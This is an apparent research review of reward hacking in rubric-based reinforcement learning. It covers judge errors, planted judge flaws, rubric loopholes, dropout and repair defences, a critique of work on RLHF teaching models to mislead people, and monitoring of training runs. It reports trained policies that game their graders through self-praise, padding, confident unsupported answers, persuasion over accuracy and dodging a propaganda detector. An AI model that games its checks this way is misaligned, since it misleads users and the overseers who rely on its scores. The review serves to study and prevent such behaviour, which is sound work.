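A policy that repeats one word is easy to catch, but detecting a problem in fluent answers takes another grader. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and scientific questions. During training, a single judge applied the rubrics to produce the proxy reward. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then graded the same answers against the same rubrics to produce a reference reward, which was never used in training. Any gap between the two rewards therefore came from the judges.

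The researchers compared a weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Before training, the weak judge agreed with the reference judges' majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones. The strong judge agreed on 92% of each.

Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had just started to credit, and calculated how many of them all three reference judges rejected. If $n_k$ is 1 for a newly credited criterion, $r_k$ is 1 for one that all three reject, and $w_k$ is the criterion's weight, the share of wrong credits is

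$$\frac{\sum_k w_k n_k r_k}{\sum_k w_k n_k}.$$

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

Some of the rise might be due to real improvements running out, because the judge's random errors would then make up more of the new credits. But the policy trained with the weak judge also declined on HealthBench, the set of medical conversations, where its score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the proxy reward was still rising. With the strong judge, the HealthBench score kept improving to the end.

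The researchers had GPT-5.4 describe each of the 53,447 wrong credits and sorted them into three kinds. In 36%, the answer met only part of a criterion. In 35%, the judge credited something the answer had never stated, and in 29% it accepted a related but different point. For example, an explanation of "slashed" might get credit for describing the writer's attitude when it had only mentioned the size of the cut. The strong judge made about a seventh as many mistakes, in nearly the same proportions, so splitting two-part criteria would probably help with either judge.

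### Which flaws a policy finds first

Real judges have many flaws at once, so it is hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known flaws by adding a bonus of 0.5 to an ordinary judge's score whenever an answer had a chosen feature: particular words, good wishes, self-praise or a set format. They then trained a small model with each bonus on two tasks.

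The policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight runs. The researchers suspect that in the other two, the feature was too rare for the policy to find in time. The table shows when each exploit took hold, meaning when the proxy reward had diverged from the ordinary judge's score and the feature had become common in high-scoring answers. The odds ratio, calculated from the first 60 steps, is above 1 if the feature was more common in good answers than in poor ones.

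| Task | Feature that earned the bonus | Odds ratio | Step at which the exploit took hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Following instructions | Set format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Following instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Medical questions | Good wishes | 1.02 | 68 |
| Medical questions | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Medical questions | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

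Within each task, the policy was quicker to exploit features that were more common in good answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that training reinforces such a feature along with the good answers that contain it. The evidence comes from only six runs, but the explanation is plausible.

How fast an exploit spread afterwards seemed to depend on how easily the model could produce it. When asked directly, the model produced the words, wishes and self-praise at least 95% of the time, but the format only 66% of the time. The format exploit also spread the slowest.

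These results are a bad sign for explanations of irony. "The praise clashes with the situation" correctly explains many ironic remarks, so it will be common in good answers, and any model can write it. A policy would probably learn it early and soon use it for remarks where it is wrong.

The exploits also made the model perform worse. On HealthBench, it scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a bonus, and 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise.

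### Flaws in the rubric itself

A better judge reduces grading mistakes, but it can't fix a bad rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three reference judges compare the original model's answers with those of the medical model trained with the strong judge. With the rubrics, the judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, the same judges preferred the original model on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers were 1.07 points more complete but 0.85 points less accurate, 1.10 less relevant and 2.91 less concise.

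About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% rewarded avoiding errors and other faults. A policy could therefore gain reward by writing more, even if some of the additions were false. The researchers didn't train on rebalanced rubrics, so they haven't shown that the imbalance caused the decline. HealthBench also mostly rewards inclusion, so the strong judge's rising score there doesn't prove that the answers improved overall.

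The constructed rubric for "slashed" has the same kind of flaw, because even a perfect judge would score the wrong answer, C, as highly as the correct answer, A.

Rubrics can also penalise an honest admission that the evidence doesn't settle a question. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ImpossibleRubrics*, had eleven models write rubrics for questions of this kind. Another model then wrote answers designed to score as highly as possible. An unsupported answer scored at least as well as an honest one on 8% to 26% of 150 tasks, depending on which model had written the rubrics. One question was about the probability that a drug prevents certain outcomes of COVID-19, and the evidence included no trials on preventing infection. The rubric gave full credit for answering zero on prevention, so that answer scored 100, while an honest one scored 36.

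The rates depend heavily on how the researchers decided an answer was unsupported. Three versions of the checking step gave rates of 33%, 67% and 76% for the same set of 45 rubrics and answers.

"Great, another two-hour meeting." raises the same difficulty if the policy has no information about the writer. The best answer may be that the remark is probably ironic but could be sincere. A rubric whose main criterion is "identifies the remark as ironic" would score a more confident answer higher. Qin and colleagues didn't test irony, and the answers they studied came from a model told to attack the rubric, not from one that had learned to do so in training.

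### Dropping and repairing criteria

One defence is to keep changing which criteria count. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo et al., 2026) removed a random 30% to 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step. The remaining criteria were the same for every answer in a group, so the scores were still comparable. GPT-4o-mini graded answers during training, and every 20 steps Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the policy's answers to questions from other datasets. The table gives Claude's scores for an 8-billion-parameter policy.

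| Criteria dropped | Medicine, best score | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, best score | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. Ending the ordinary science run at its best point would have kept a score of 67.5, about ten points above the late average with dropout. Dropout is still useful when frequent checks with a stronger judge are impractical. Most of the smaller models also benefited, but one setting showed no gain, and dropping 60% of the criteria was slightly worse than dropping none. Each result comes from a single run.

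Without dropout, the late answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, which met criteria about structure but had little content. Dropout kept the answers more varied.

Rubrics often contain near-duplicate criteria, so a policy can still earn reward from one when the other is dropped. With 50% dropout, both are dropped only a quarter of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria together, which improved the scores the stronger judge gave in both fields and at every model size.

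Dropout could do harm if one criterion covers the main point. Without the criterion that "slashed" presents the cut less favourably, the mistaken answer C would score 1.00 and the correct answer A only 0.66. For interpretations, it would probably be safer to keep the main criterion at every step and drop only the others.

Another defence is to look for loopholes in the rubric before training. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used one model to write an answer that met every criterion but had a serious defect. If a second model confirmed the defect, a third revised the rubric. The program kept the revision only if the flawed answer now lost credit and a reviewing model approved. The process repeated for up to seven rounds.

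The vaguer criterion in the rubric for "slashed" gave answer C full marks. A successful fix would state which verb is kinder to the minister.

The revised rubrics identified the better of two answers 77.1% of the time on average, compared with 70.1% for the unrevised ones. Policies trained on them had the best results in 13 of 15 comparisons. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacking model described possible defects instead of writing out flawed answers. The evidence on reward hacking is indirect, since better final scores don't show whether the proxy and reference rewards diverged during training.

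This kind of repair also works only if the models detect the defect. If they all interpret the consultant's remark as mockery, none will flag a rubric that rewards that reading. Careful readers can find "trimmed" either neutral or mildly approving, so a repair might make the rubric require one of two reasonable readings.

### Whether training teaches models to mislead people

A policy can also exploit the mistakes of human raters. The 2024 paper *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* reported that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made models better at convincing people that their answers to programming problems and questions about long stories were right, without making the answers more accurate. The paper presented this as an unintended effect of ordinary training.

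Researchers who set out to build on the paper later found serious problems in the story task. The code cut each story to 482 tokens, so the policy usually didn't have enough of the text to determine the answer. The reward model received none of the story, and the training could reward the policy only for arguing persuasively. When the researchers ran the original code, the policy ended up choosing the same option, A or B, about 98% of the time.

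The critics then switched to a model that could read the full stories, gave the reward model the full stories too, and asked the policy to reason before answering. With these changes, accuracy rose along with the reward. When they cut the text again in the new setup, accuracy was much lower than with full stories, but it didn't fall during training as it had originally. So the missing text can't fully explain the original decline, and the change of model or prompt may have mattered too.

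The first author replied that cutting long texts is common in practice, and that hiding the story imitated raters who don't have time to read it. The critics reran only one version of the story task and none of the experiments with people. They found that the code also cut short about 30% of the programming problems. They didn't rerun that task, but they doubted that the flaws explained most of the programming result.

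The story task is therefore poor evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. The programming result still holds, despite some doubts about its setup, and so does the narrower claim that training can reward persuasion over accuracy when the grader can't check an answer against the evidence. The critics accept the general risk and say it has already occurred in products trained on user feedback.

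A rater who sees a tweet without the message it replied to can judge whether an explanation of the tweet's irony or sincerity is convincing, but often can't tell whether the explanation is right. If those ratings become the reward, the policy may learn to argue more convincingly for wrong readings.

### What to expect for irony and propaganda

Most of these findings come from other tasks, so what they imply for irony and propaganda is largely prediction:

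| Predicted exploit | Evidence from other tasks | Evidence from irony or propaganda |
|---|---|---|
| Calling sincere remarks ironic | A humour judge rewarded mismatches that weren't jokes | False positives rose in *SarcasmReasoner*, but the cause is unclear |
| Using one stock explanation for everything | Headline jokes and scientific answers became repetitive | None yet |
| Listing every possible connotation | Medical answers became longer and less accurate | None yet |
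| Giving a confident reading of an ambiguous remark | Generated rubrics gave high scores to unsupported answers | None yet |
| Avoiding words that a propaganda detector flags while keeping the message | Policies learned to use words that earned a bonus | People who checked 50 articles found almost no propaganda |

Over-detection is the only one of these exploits with some direct evidence, which is the rise in false positives in *SarcasmReasoner*. That policy may have exploited the reward model, or it may just have become more likely to answer "sarcastic". A reward for the correct label should limit over-detection, so the exploit is more likely where a judge scores only the explanation.

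The error could also go the other way. The meme model that trained on its own majority answers drifted towards answering "not hateful", and a judge that accepts sincere readings too readily would probably push a policy towards missing irony.

The human check on Jose and colleagues' fine-tuned model is somewhat reassuring. But longer training against the same detector might still teach a model to replace "slashed" with an equally hostile phrase that the detector misses.

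### Monitoring a training run

Two methods can give cheap warnings. Mahmoud and colleagues had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those same answers were without it. If $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token, the gap is

$$\Delta = \text{average of } (\ell_{\text{without rubric}} - \ell_{\text{with rubric}}).$$

The gap moves towards zero as the policy learns to write such answers unprompted. In all four main runs, its correlation with the reference reward was between 0.91 and 0.97, and it peaked within 100 steps of that reward's peak. But the gap can't reveal a bad rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, it kept closing even though judges without the rubric preferred the original model.

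Wang and colleagues instead had a language model search the training logs for habits that became more common over time. The best version of this method dated the six exploits to within 20 steps on average, while monitors that examined each step separately missed three of them. All six runs contained an exploit, so the test doesn't measure how often the method raises false alarms.

Neither method can establish what a remark means, so a project on irony also needs people. A reasonable procedure would be:

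1. **Keep a reference grader out of training.** For intended irony, this should include labels from the authors themselves. A panel of models from other developers can do the more frequent checks, every 20 to 25 steps, on a fixed set of texts.
2. **Measure the training judge's errors on the policy's current answers.** People should check samples of both accepted and rejected answers, weighted by how common each is. If the judge accepted 10% of wrong explanations before training and now accepts 40%, while still rejecting 10% of right ones, $J$ has fallen from 0.8 to 0.5.
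3. **Have people read answers blind.** Readers who know the context should compare the current policy's explanations with the starting model's, in random order. They should say separately which is more convincing and which is right. With 100 comparisons, a result of 61 to 39 is about the smallest that chance is unlikely to explain.
4. **Score contested texts separately.** On clear remarks, track missed irony and false positives. On remarks that divide readers, compare the policy's stated probabilities with the actual split. If the policy grows more certain while the readers remain divided, it may be learning a stock reading.
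5. **Choose a stopping rule in advance.** One option is to stop after three checks without a new best reference score and go back to the best version. Training should also stop if false positives on clearly sincere remarks pass an agreed limit, even if the average score is still rising.

The samples should cover more than one temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's outputs are. Some of Lange's policies wrote normal captions at the usual temperature, but at other temperatures their captions were far too long or mixed several languages.

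The final evaluation needs texts that nobody used to choose the stopping point, because the best score from many checks will be partly due to luck. If the reference score never rises, the grader probably needs replacing. Training harder on the same reward may only produce a collapse like the one in the humour experiments.
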